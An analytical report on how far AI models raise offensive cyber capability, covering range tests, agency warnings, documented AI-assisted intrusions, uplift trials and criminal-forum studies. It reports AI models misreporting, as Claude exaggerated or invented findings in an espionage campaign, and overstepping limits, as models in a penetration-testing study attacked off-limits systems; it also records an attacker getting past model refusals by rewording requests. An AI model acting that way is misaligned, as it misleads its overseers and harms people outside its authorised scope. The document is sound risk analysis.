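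The time horizon is also only as accurate as the estimates of human time behind it. The 20 hours for The Last Ones is AISI's estimate, and AISI couldn't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is. If the horizon doubles every five months, it should have grown by a factor of about 2.6 between April and mid-November. The Zero Energy result fits that trend fairly well if an expert would need 50 hours to complete the range, but it implies much faster progress if an expert would need 500. AISI sees no evidence of a slowdown, which seems right, but that is consistent with either rate of progress.

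### Nobody was watching

The main objection to all these results is that the simulated networks don't respond to attacks. The Last Ones has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that succeeds there after many clumsy attempts scores the same as a careful intruder would.

The models succeeded on Zero Energy even though it had defensive software and a design that experts had reviewed, so the old range's weak security can't fully explain their results. But nobody at the invented company read the warnings, reset passwords or disconnected machines, and the models lost nothing by being noisy. The result therefore doesn't show whether they could stay hidden or keep their access on a live network.

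A security team would matter a great deal in an attack that takes 15 hours. Suppose the team has a 5% chance each hour of noticing the intruder and throwing it out. (The figure is invented. A good team facing a noisy intruder would do much better, and many companies have no team at all.) The chance of surviving for T hours is then 0.95^T:

- GPT-6 Astra's median run, 42.6 hours: 11%
- GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, 15.4 hours: 45%
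- GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, 5.3 hours: 76%

The two models were equally successful on Zero Energy itself and differed only in speed and price. The newer model would succeed about four times as often on a network with this hypothetical team of defenders. So a range without defenders can overstate what a model could do to a well-run company and understate the difference between models.

There is a little evidence about stealth. Irregular's 22 short challenges cover evasion, attacking networks and finding flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once, so it solved all but at most two of the evasion challenges. But solving a challenge once in several attempts is much easier than staying unnoticed for 15 hours, because an intruder who gets caught doesn't usually get another try.

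Evaluators can add a defender to the test network. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research institute RAND, recommends this, and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a way to do it using two AI agents, an attacker and a defender, both running Claude Opus 4.6. In one exercise without the defender, on a network of 30 machines with weak passwords and traces of earlier break-ins, the attacker found 13 machines and took full control of 11 in just over four hours. The same model had failed to finish The Last Ones. A headline that a model has taken over a network therefore means very little without a description of the network, and evaluators have to compare any result with a defender to an undefended run on the same network.

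### The NCSC's warning

On 1 December 2026, the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC assessed them in a post by Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Its judgements are more cautious than its title suggests. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the post describes the result as a significant step up but not as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today".

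The NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into a proportion of British company networks, especially those that don't meet the government's security standards. It gives no figure. One of the standards it names, Cyber Essentials, covers only basic precautions. The agency adds that defenders could probably detect such attacks, though detection helps only if somebody responds in time.

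This reading of the evidence seems fair, because a model that can take over a carefully secured network should manage many poorly secured ones, at least where nobody is monitoring them. It is less clear that a model could get into a network in the first place, since the models in Zero Energy effectively had access from the start. Perhaps for that reason, the NCSC's advice concentrates on computers exposed to the internet. The NCSC tells companies to take offline whatever doesn't need to be exposed and to install fixes on the rest within hours. It also says that any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date.

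### From a completed attack to more harm

The Last Ones and Zero Energy directly support the conclusion that a model can carry out an attack from a foothold to control of a network. To conclude that a particular person would do more damage with the model than before, we would also need to know what that person could already do, whether they can get the model, and what else stands in their way. AISI didn't measure how much the models it tested would help a human attacker.

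In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that researchers often confuse a model's capability with the risk it poses. Assessing a risk normally means identifying something that could go wrong, then estimating how often it will happen and how bad it would be. A capability test identifies what could go wrong and gives a little information about how often it will happen. How often attackers will use a model also depends on whether it saves them money, lets them attack more victims at once, takes little expertise to use, and gets past defences at least as well as their current methods. The severity of the harm depends on who adopts the model, whether it makes new attacks possible, and how many new people it turns into attackers.

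Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Language models write good fraudulent emails, but the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing between 2022 and 2023, despite the release of ChatGPT. An industry group that counts phishing attacks recorded a sudden drop in 2023, after the company Freenom stopped giving away web addresses. The supply of free web addresses had apparently limited the fraudsters, and better writing didn't increase that supply. They also cite Herley's argument that some scammers write implausible emails on purpose, because only the most gullible people reply. A model that writes convincingly doesn't help those scammers.

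The phishing figures prove a little less than they seem to, because they count attacks, and a better email might fool more people without anyone sending more emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also accept that adoption may just be gradual. But the reasoning is sound, and it applies to intrusions too. If a gang's main difficulty is laundering the ransom, a model that takes over networks faster won't help it much.

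Lukošiūtė and Swanda's argument is more useful as a list of things to check than as a reason for doubt, and newer test networks change some of the answers. The median cost of $168 per network is low, and attackers can run many copies of a model at once. The models in Zero Energy needed only a goal, so the human contributed no expertise once the run had started. It is still unknown whether the models can get past defences when a security team is on duty. In early 2025, Lukošiūtė and Swanda could reasonably judge that chatbots answering hackers' questions posed only a moderate risk, but that judgement doesn't apply to an agent that takes over a network by itself.

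Access is a further obstacle. AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, and OpenAI reserves the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 for approved security professionals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% is enough for somebody who wants one answer and is willing to ask repeatedly, but it is much less useful for a 15-hour attack, in which the model has to keep cooperating while the company watches for abuse. This protection is probably temporary, because open-weight models are only months behind.

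How much a person gains also depends on what they could do before. An expert's 20 hours on The Last Ones would cost $300 at $15 an hour, compared with about $121 for an expensive but reliable model. Saving about $179 matters little to a gang that expects a six-figure ransom. The gang gains more by freeing the expert's 20 hours to supervise several attacks at once, if it has enough footholds and enough people to negotiate with the extra victims.

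In principle, novices gain most, because they couldn't have completed the attack without a model. RAND thinks the remaining technical hurdle, installing and running an AI agent, is quickly getting easier to clear, partly because chatbots can help. It also saw one model save time and money by continuing an attack that a different model had started on the same system, which suggests that a half-repaired network could be an easy target for the next attacker. But the ranges don't test three things a novice still needs: a foothold, a model that won't refuse the task, and a way to profit from controlling a network without getting caught.

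A week before the Zero Energy results, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses those attackers used were new.

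## What documented intrusions show about attacker skill

Real intrusions include much of what test networks leave out. In the best-documented cases, people with limited skill used models to break into poorly protected organisations, and skilled groups used them to attack more targets with less work. None of the cases clearly shows a model helping an expert do something that experts couldn't do before. How much the models added is also uncertain, because nobody knows what the same attackers would have done without them.

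AI models may help attackers in three ways. They may make a novice competent, though that novice will mostly use methods that ordinary precautions already stop. They may help a competent attacker work faster, which leaves defenders less time to respond. They may also help an expert develop a new method, which might get past a company that has done everything right.

### Six hundred firewalls

A firewall controls the traffic between a company's network and the internet. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud computing company, AWS, describes the attacker as one person or a small group with low to medium skill, probably after money. The owners had left the firewalls' login pages open to the internet, with weak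 passwords and no second check of identity. AWS saw no sign that the attacker exploited a flaw in the firewalls.

That is about 15 firewalls a day. Fewer than 600 organisations were affected, because some owned several firewalls. AWS also found that the attacker took over the central account systems of "multiple" organisations, but AWS did not say how many.

The attacker used at least two commercial models to write the software, plan the attacks and suggest what to try next inside a victim's network. The attacker could run standard tools but struggled whenever a network didn't match the plan, and couldn't repair an exploit that failed. The attacker's notes record repeated failures against systems whose owners had installed the latest fixes or closed off unneeded connections, and the attacker usually moved on from these to an easier victim. The attacker also targeted backup servers, as attackers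 often do just before deploying ransomware, but AWS doesn't report that any ransomware followed.

AWS thinks an operation of this size would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team. That is plausible for the software, since the attacker had the variety of custom tools one would expect from a well-funded group of programmers, although many of the tools broke easily. It is less convincing for the break-ins to the 600 firewalls, because programs that try common passwords on every device they can find are decades old, and a novice could have downloaded one. The models probably made the most difference after the attacker got in, but the attacker also kept failing at that stage.

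The evidence is good because it comes from the attacker, who left attack plans, source code and victims' details on a publicly accessible server.

### Fourteen companies

In another case, researchers could read almost everything the attacker had asked a model to do. He had put AI agents on a server he had broken into. The server's owner noticed, copied the attacker's files and passed them to a friend at OALABS, a group that analyses malicious software. The files contained more than 1,000 sessions, mostly with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, and documented the breach of at least 14 companies.

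Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker who often gave Claude only vague instructions. Claude examined the target, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, checked that they had worked and collected data. The researchers concluded that Claude supplied much of the technical ability he seemed to lack. His carelessness supports their low opinion of his skill. For example, he once asked Claude to help with his CV, which gave his full name, location and education.

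However, his files included several copies of Claude Code stolen from other people, and he apparently took them routinely. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* traces the one he was using to a software developer whose server somebody broke into on 2 February 2026. An attacker who can do that has some skill, unless he used a previously stolen copy of Claude to help him.

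The models' safeguards hardly slowed the attacker down, though both models were at least a generation old. Claude flagged nine policy violations and OpenAI's Codex flagged one, and he got around most of them by rewording the request. Most of the refusals came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data. The models eventually suggested ways to do it and estimated what the data might be worth, but nothing in the logs confirms that he earned anything.

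This is the strongest public evidence that a model can make a near-novice competent, at least at breaking in, but it doesn't show how often that works. Fourteen breaches would be alarming if he made 20 attempts, but would mostly reflect persistence if he made 5,000.

### A state-backed group

The best-known case involved much more capable attackers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means three to five, the group succeeded against about 10% to 17% of its targets.

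The operators chose the targets and built software that split each attack into small jobs for several copies of Claude. They approved the important steps, such as moving from examining a target to attacking it, and decided which data to keep. Claude did the rest, which Anthropic estimates at 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the person for five to twenty minutes. The person's share of the total working time in these examples was therefore between about 1% and 14%.

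There are several reasons to doubt that the model mattered as much as these percentages suggest.

- They measure labour, not skill. They apparently leave out the work of building the software that directed Claude, and approving an attack takes little time but may take a lot of experience.

- Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. If the operators also worked by hand or used other models, Claude's true share was smaller.

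- Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and "discoveries" that were already public, so somebody had to check everything.

- Anthropic treats the speed of the requests, several per second at the peak, as proof that the model was working by itself. The speed does rule out a person typing each request. But ordinary scanning programs are also faster than people, and the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools.

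- Outsiders can't easily check the account. It names no victims, gives no evidence for the attribution and lists no technical traces that other defenders could look for. Anthropic also sells the model, and ends by encouraging security teams to use AI.

None of this makes the account false, and a company has little to gain from inventing a story in which its own product was used to attack governments. The case is good evidence that a competent group can hand over most of the routine work to a model. Anthropic also predicted that less experienced groups could now run similar campaigns, but the operators in this case were well-funded professionals, so it is not evidence about what novices can do.

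### A hacktivist and two students

Anthropic had better evidence for that prediction a year later. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist who, working alone, targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties, news outlets and think tanks. The hacktivist gained internal access to at least 14 of them, then built a search engine containing tens of millions of records, many of them from earlier leaks, so that anyone could search by name for people connected with one political movement.

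Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning low-level hacktivists into something like a state-backed group. The results fit that description, but it isn't clear that the hacktivist was low-level to begin with. Anthropic doesn't describe anything he or she did before using Claude, and a hacktivist who was already a capable programmer would have left much the same traces.

The same problem arises with a Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two undergraduates. The group targeted about 50 organisations and broke into an education company and a retailer, among others. It had Claude search security products for flaws around the clock, and confirmed several previously unknown ones on its own test copies. One of the students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, so the two were probably closer to junior professionals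 than to novices.

Previously unknown flaws are the closest these cases come to an expert doing something new. The hacktivist also used one, in the website software WordPress, and it worked on at least four sites. Human experts have always found unknown flaws, but the pace stands out here. One of the espionage group's automated searches produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic concluded that none of the operations it described depended on an entirely new technique.

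In most of the cases, the attackers worked quickly and on a large scale. Anthropic links several criminals to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. One intrusion went from a single stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, the attackers broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. People still chose the targets, reviewed the stolen data and handled the money. The most automated operations did not necessarily do the most harm, since a person directed every step in several of the worst breaches.

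### The European Commission

The attack on the European Commission, the most prominent victim so far, provides the least evidence about attacker skill. The Commission detected the attack on 22 October 2026 and acknowledged it publicly four weeks later. According to *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026), the attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and other staff services for more than ten days. The Commission caused some of the disruption by taking services offline as a precaution. *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that investigators later found the attack had exposed the names and email addresses of people using EU Academy, a training website.

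A spokesman confirmed that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool but declined to name the tool, identify the attackers or assess the scale of the attack, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). POLITICO reported that the tool was ARTEX, an open-source hacking platform. Even if that is right, using ARTEX doesn't show how skilled the attackers were, because the FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

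### The missing comparison

Uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with a model and what he would have achieved without it, and investigators of a real intrusion see only the first. The OALABS attacker breached 14 companies with Claude. If he would have breached none without it, the uplift was 14 companies. If he would have breached ten using stolen passwords he had bought, it was four. The logs are consistent with both. They show that he relied on Claude to write exploits, which he probably couldn't have written himself, but he could have looked for someone selling stolen passwords instead.

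Comparing an attacker's current work with his earlier work would help, but attackers change names and rarely leave a record of what they did before. Investigators therefore tend to compare what they found with what they think such an attack used to require. AWS did this when it judged that the firewall attacker would once have needed a bigger team. Experienced investigators can make that judgement reasonably well for software, because they know how long it takes to write, but much less well for the number of victims, which also depends on luck, patience and how many firewalls have weak passwords.

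The published cases are also an unusual sample of attackers. Anthropic chose its 2026 cases because they were notable and says they aren't typical. AWS and OALABS got their evidence because the attackers were careless. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco's researchers also benefited from carelessness, studying chat histories that hackers had accidentally left online. Skilled attackers are presumably less likely to make that mistake, so recovered logs probably overrepresent amateurs.

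Documented intrusions can show that a near-novice with a model is able to breach a company, but they can't show how likely that is, because failed attempts by novices are rarely reported. If 1,000 novices used models to attack companies and ten got in, almost all the case studies would be about those ten.

### Trials with and without a model

Researchers can supply the missing comparison by giving a model to some people and not to others. The largest such trial of attack skills, which AISI commissioned from RAND, ran from September 2025 to January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers gave 157 people, some novices and some with technical backgrounds, three multi-stage attack exercises. Half could use leading chatbots of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1,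 and half had no AI.

The differences between participants with and without AI were mostly too small to rule out chance. On the easiest exercise, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technical participants by 5. Almost nobody finished the harder exercises, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions, which suggests that AI helped them more with getting started than with carrying on. The AI refused at least one request from half of the participants who had it.

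"Not statistically significant" doesn't mean that AI made no difference. Suppose half of the participants were novices, so that there were about 40 in each group, and 30% of them finished. The margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about

1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 40) = 0.20

or 20 percentage points. An effect of 18 points, which would matter a great deal if it were real, could easily fail to show up as significant. The trial is good evidence against a huge effect from the chatbots of 2025 and weak evidence against a moderate one.

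It was also out of date almost immediately. In April 2026, some of the same researchers gave the exercises to Claude Code, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. RAND reports that it solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no real security knowledge in their instructions and intervened only when a program got stuck. People without AI had almost never finished the harder exercises, so the result implies an enormous uplift for a novice who can install the agent. But the follow-up involved no novices, and nobody was defending the systems.

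In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 penetration testers, nearly all with substantial practical experience, and paired them by experience. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheap open-weight model. Everyone had eight hours to attack identical copies of a simulated company network, starting from outside. The researchers scored each confirmed weakness by severity. They also ran the model once by itself.

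| Result | 20 people with the model | 20 people without it | Model alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confirmed findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | – |
| Got into the internal network | 13 | 3 | No |
| Attacked something off limits | 15 | 2 | Yes |

The person with the model did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen of the 20 people with the model reached the internal network, compared with 3 of the 20 without it. That is a difference of 50 percentage points, and probably at least 24 after allowing for the small groups. The model cost about $7.50 per person. This is by far the clearest evidence that a model makes competent attackers more productive, although it comes from one network and one model.

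The attacks on off-limits systems are a serious problem for legitimate testers, who may only touch the systems their client has agreed to. They would matter less to a criminal, although attacking more machines increases the chance of being noticed.

Yu and colleagues suggest that people and models together get further than either does alone. The comparison with unaided people supports this, but the comparison with the unaided model is much weaker evidence because it relies on a single run, which could have failed by chance. If the model alone had the same 65% chance of getting inside as it had with a person, one run would still fail about a third of the time.

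The records of individual sessions show more clearly what the participants contributed. In one session, the model responded that it had run out of ways to get further. The participant told it to keep looking, and it eventually reached the internal network. Another participant got a similar message after gaining a foothold, believed it and stopped. Experience may help a person decide when to ignore such a message, but so might persistence.

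The experiment produced no evidence that models help experts do something new. Of the 13 people who got in with the model, 12 used the same route. Two of the three who got in without it found a route that nobody with the model managed to use. The group without the model also found 16 weaknesses that the other group missed, 11 of them serious, and one of its members got the highest score overall. A model may lead good testers to the same obvious routes, which would make their attacks easier to predict.

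A hacking contest run by the training company Hack The Box suggests that the most skilled teams gain most from AI agents. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't. Teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as teams without it, and elite teams with AI completed up to 4.1 times as many as elite teams without it. The contest wasn't a randomised trial, so the elite teams that used AI may have been better or more motivated than those that didn't.

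This looks like the opposite of the RAND trial, in which novices seemed to gain more than technical people. Both results could be right, because a model helps most with tasks that are slightly too hard for the person using it. Technical people can often complete an easy exercise alone, which leaves them little room to improve. Novices with a 2025 chatbot still failed at a very hard exercise, while experts knew enough to use its help.

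As models improve, novices can do more tasks with their help, and the user's own skill matters less. RAND's second test suggests that this has already happened for its exercises. It had not happened on Yu and colleagues' network, at least with a cheap model. Of the 20 experienced people who had the model's help there, 7 never got past the outer systems.

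## How widely attackers use models

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of attackers who use AI, and individual intrusions can't show how common AI use is. Until the end of 2025, criminals on open forums were getting little help from models in breaking into networks. British officials have seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but nobody has shown that AI has raised the total number of attacks.

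### Three years of forum threads

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied what criminals tell each other about AI. They used CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They searched it for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", and kept the 97,895 threads that began between 1 November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, and 10 December 2025.

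Hughes and colleagues read more than 3,200 of these threads by hand. They chose 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics that a sorting program had identified. A language model running on their own computers selected the other 2,603, which it classified as being about "vibe coding", or describing a program to a model in ordinary words and letting it write the code. About a fifth of the model's selections were irrelevant. The rest were longer and more detailed than most threads, and the researchers warn that reading only those would have given a misleading picture, because they left out more common uses of AI.

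The researchers compared the threads with two scenarios. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", AI agents do most of the work of a criminal gang, and one person can buy and run the whole system. That would change the criminal economy as much as the earlier move to renting out tools and services. In "vibercrime", coding assistants bring in more newcomers and let skilled programmers maintain more projects, but the business of cybercrime stays much the same.

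Even the claims about vibercrime were exaggerated. Beginners showed plenty of interest in "Dark AI", chatbots such as WormGPT that sellers advertised as unrestricted, but they mostly asked for free access or speculated about the future. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had learned to hack or built working tools with these chatbots. The apparent developers of one chatbot eventually admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT and that anyone could get equally good results elsewhere.

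People who could already program found models useful, mainly for the ordinary coding questions they used to look up online. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a model to find a new vulnerability or meaningfully improve malicious code. Beginners had less reason to use models, since they could get ready-made scripts that worked better.

Hughes and colleagues also argue that programming isn't what holds most criminals back. Running a criminal business involves a lot of dull work, such as managing servers, dealing with customers and turning the proceeds into usable money. AI agents might be good at some of this, but the forums contained almost no discussion of using them for it.

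AI had become common in schemes that earn very little per attempt, such as romance fraud, running fake social media accounts, and filling websites with junk articles to collect advertising money. These schemes already depended on automation. Some operators were also losing money because of AI. Google's AI summaries were taking visitors from the junk websites, and some romance fraudsters complained that lonely people now talked to chatbots instead.

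The companies' safeguards seemed to help too. From late 2024, forum members complained that ways around them were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Open-weight models didn't have that problem, but members found them slower and much less capable. Hughes and colleagues, who are openly critical of the AI industry, call the safeguards' apparent success a surprising result for a critical paper, which makes the finding more believable.

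### What the forums leave out

Anyone can join these forums, so the study provides little evidence about invitation-only groups, established gangs or states. Some criminals may have moved to private channels on services such as Telegram. Anyone who finds a profitable method also has good reason not to share it with thousands of potential competitors.

Hughes and colleagues reply that if models had made a real difference, somebody would be selling tools or lessons based on them. Sellers on these forums would gladly advertise AI, but the researchers found only trivial products. This argument is good for tools that criminals have to buy from each other, but weaker for AI agents, which attackers can get directly from legitimate companies. When forum members asked for certain kinds of automated bot, others usually told them to use the companies' own agents. The novice who breached 14 companies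 with Claude Code didn't need a criminal supplier for it, so his success would not have shown up in the criminal market.

A bigger limitation is that the study ends in December 2025, when no model had yet completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network. Hughes and colleagues claim only that there was no evidence of major disruption up to then, and they say a major innovation could spread in 2026.

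### Hutchins and Ottenheimer

Marcus Hutchins (MalwareTech) argued in September 2026 that little had changed. He said most criminals use whatever is good enough, cheap and easy to maintain, which usually means renting a ready-made service instead of building something with AI. This fits what Hughes and colleagues found, though Hutchins drew on different evidence, from more than a decade of examining criminals' servers and source code.

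He also calculated that AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview would have cost $2,500 to $12,500 per attempt. The model succeeded in three attempts out of ten, so each success would cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000, enough to hire several people.

The security writer Davi Ottenheimer replied to Hutchins in flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*. He agrees with Hutchins about how companies should defend themselves, but disagrees with Hutchins's reasoning. Some of his objections are better than others.

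- Hutchins accepts CrowdStrike's figures for how quickly intruders move but dismisses its 89% rise in attacks by AI-enabled groups, although both come from the same report. This isn't as inconsistent as it sounds. The time between two events on a network is fairly easy to measure, whereas somebody has to decide which groups count as AI-enabled.

- Nobody else can check what Hutchins saw on criminals' servers. That is true, and it matters because his claim that most attackers aren't adopting AI rests mainly on his own experience.

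- Only about forty approved organisations could use Mythos Preview, so its price is irrelevant to criminals. Ottenheimer says he matched two of its best-known discoveries for 75 cents with a tool of his own. He is right about access, but finding two flaws is a much smaller job than taking over a network, so the 75 cents isn't a fair comparison either.

- Intruders were getting faster before ChatGPT, but Ottenheimer points out that programmers could already use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, from June 2021. It is hard to see how an early tool for completing lines of code could have made much difference to how fast intruders spread through a network.

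- Hutchins leaves out the attacker who breached 14 companies. This is a serious omission, but one attacker can't show that most attackers are doing the same.

Ottenheimer shows that Hutchins hasn't proved AI attacks are rare, but doesn't show that they are common. Hutchins's prices are also out of date. They seem to be based on the full rate for every token, despite the large discounts for text a model has already processed, and by November a newer model was taking over a harder network for a median of $168.

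His argument about convenience has held up better, but it now supports the opposite conclusion. If criminals choose whatever is ready-made and cheap, they will probably start using AI once somebody packages it into a tool for them.

### The autumn of 2026

Agentic offensive frameworks are programs that direct AI agents through a security test. Their developers meant them for people with permission to attack a network, but attackers have used them too. On 30 October 2026, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* gave advice on dealing with those attackers. On 24 November, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin, the agency attributed the growth largely to how easy the frameworks are to get, together with capable open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones.

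Organisations in several sectors have reported incidents. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes automated attempts to break into one internet-facing service after another. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold that a person or an agent could use later.

The NCSC noted in its warning that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents ran ordinary security tools that attackers could already get. It still called the frameworks an uplift in capability, which makes sense if the uplift comes from speed, persistence and low cost. An agent can keep going until it has tried everything on a long list. It also generates a lot of conspicuous activity, so defenders can easily detect it, although the NCSC warned that future frameworks might generate less.

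The agency didn't publish a number, so a marked rise could mean an increase from five incidents a month to 20, or from 500 to 2,000.

A week earlier, Google said that Russian-speaking hackers had run the first fully automated AI cyberattack (Otto, 2026). Otto reports that the group used a system called exploit_agent, and that tools of this kind are faster but less stealthy. Google also described attackers whose agents continuously read software updates, work out which flaw each one fixes, and build an attack on anyone who hasn't installed the update.

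Mancini (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company now puts the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. This is compatible with "fully automated" if a person chose the target and started the system, and the system did everything else. That would still be a change from the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, in which people approved each important step. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said that the attackers were exploiting unfixed problems much faster and on a larger scale, without using groundbreaking methods.

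### What the counts measure

The most widely quoted figure comes from CrowdStrike. *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) reports that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89% in 2025. This figure counts attacks by groups that use AI, so it may include attacks in which they did not use it.

The number of attacks by AI-enabled groups can therefore rise without any group attacking more often. Suppose CrowdStrike knew of 10 AI-enabled groups in 2024 and 19 in 2025, and every group made 10 attacks a year. Attacks by AI-enabled groups would rise 90%, from 100 to 190, even if the nine extra groups had only used a model to correct the spelling in their emails. The 89% rise also doesn't show how common these attacks are. If the total number of attacks stayed the same, their share could have risen from 1% to 1.9%, or from 30% to 57%.

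CrowdStrike's own examples are mostly modest. Attackers used models to write phishing messages, translate them and build fake consulting firms. The company found that LameHug, the Russian program that Google calls PROMPTSTEAL, was not meaningfully more effective than ordinary malware. Several companies have written about it, so adding up their reports would count it more than once.

Investigators also have trouble telling whether an attacker used AI. They have to infer it from the speed and pattern of the attack unless the model's provider reports it or the attacker leaves files behind. A phishing email written by a model looks much like one written by a competent person, and an open-weight model on the attacker's own computer sends no records to anyone. The counts therefore miss many attacks that used AI, and may include many in which its use was trivial.

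Frameworks are easier to spot because they are noisy. Better recognition could explain some of the rise since September, especially after Google published its guidance at the end of October. It is unlikely to explain all of the rise, because the NCSC had many reports to draw on and knew which frameworks were involved.

Counting AI intrusions also requires a definition of an attacker. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Those incidents show what the models can do, but they shouldn't count as evidence that criminals have adopted such models.

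Nearly everyone who publishes figures has something to sell. CrowdStrike's head of counter-adversary operations called the situation "an AI arms race" and said security teams must work faster than their attackers, which CrowdStrike's products are meant to help them do. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) announces the threat and promotes Google AI Threat Defense on the same page. Hutchins works for Expel, another security company. The NCSC doesn't sell products, but its job is to warn people. The most credible statements are probably those that don't help the speaker's case, such as Hultquist's admission that the methods were familiar.

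### Have the totals moved?

AI-assisted attacks can increase without the total number of attacks increasing. If a gang that broke into ten companies a month by hand now breaks into the same ten with an AI framework, AI-assisted attacks rise by ten and the total doesn't change. Defenders could still notice more attacks if frameworks are easier to detect. Suppose they notice 20% of intrusions done by hand and 60% of those done with frameworks. Out of 100 intrusions, they would notice 20 if all were done by hand and 40 if half were done with frameworks.

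The total number of attacks did not seem to have changed much by September. Martin reported on 22 September that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared.

The available official figures don't cover the reported rise. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC dealt with 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May 2026. Hostile states were behind about three-quarters of attacks on infrastructure over the previous year. The count doesn't separate attacks that used AI, and without a matching count for 2025 it doesn't show whether attacks were increasing. The NCSC's latest annual review covers the year to 31 August 2026, which ended just before the reported rise began.

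Figures for losses are older still. Verizon's data stop in November 2025, and the median ransom payment had fallen slightly by then. This is some evidence that AI had not made ransomware much more profitable in 2025, but the data don't cover the autumn of 2026. Ransoms are also only part of the damage, because a company that refuses to pay may still lose weeks of work.

Attackers seem to be exploiting newly announced flaws sooner. The NCSC said in May 2025 that the time from disclosure to exploitation had already shrunk to days, and expected AI to reduce it further. Google describes agents that turn software updates into attacks, which could plausibly have that effect, but its account doesn't measure the average time to exploitation.

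A shorter delay would most affect organisations that install fixes quickly. If attackers needed one day after a fix came out instead of five, an organisation that takes 43 days to install it, the median in Verizon's data, would be exposed for 42 days instead of 38, about 11% longer. An organisation that takes three days would be exposed for two days instead of none.

### Different months, different attackers

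Most of the evidence fits together once the dates and the attackers are set side by side.

| Source | Period | Attackers covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | November 2022 to December 2025 | People on open criminal forums | Little effect on hacking |
| CrowdStrike, in Palmer | 2025 compared with 2024 | Groups the company considers AI-enabled | 89% more attacks |
| MalwareTech | Up to September 2026 | Criminals whose operations Hutchins has seen | Most not adopting AI |
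| NCSC, in Martin | September to November 2026 | Attackers whose victims reported incidents | Marked rise, no figure |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Up to November 2026 | Attackers using Gemini and other AI tools | First fully automated attack |

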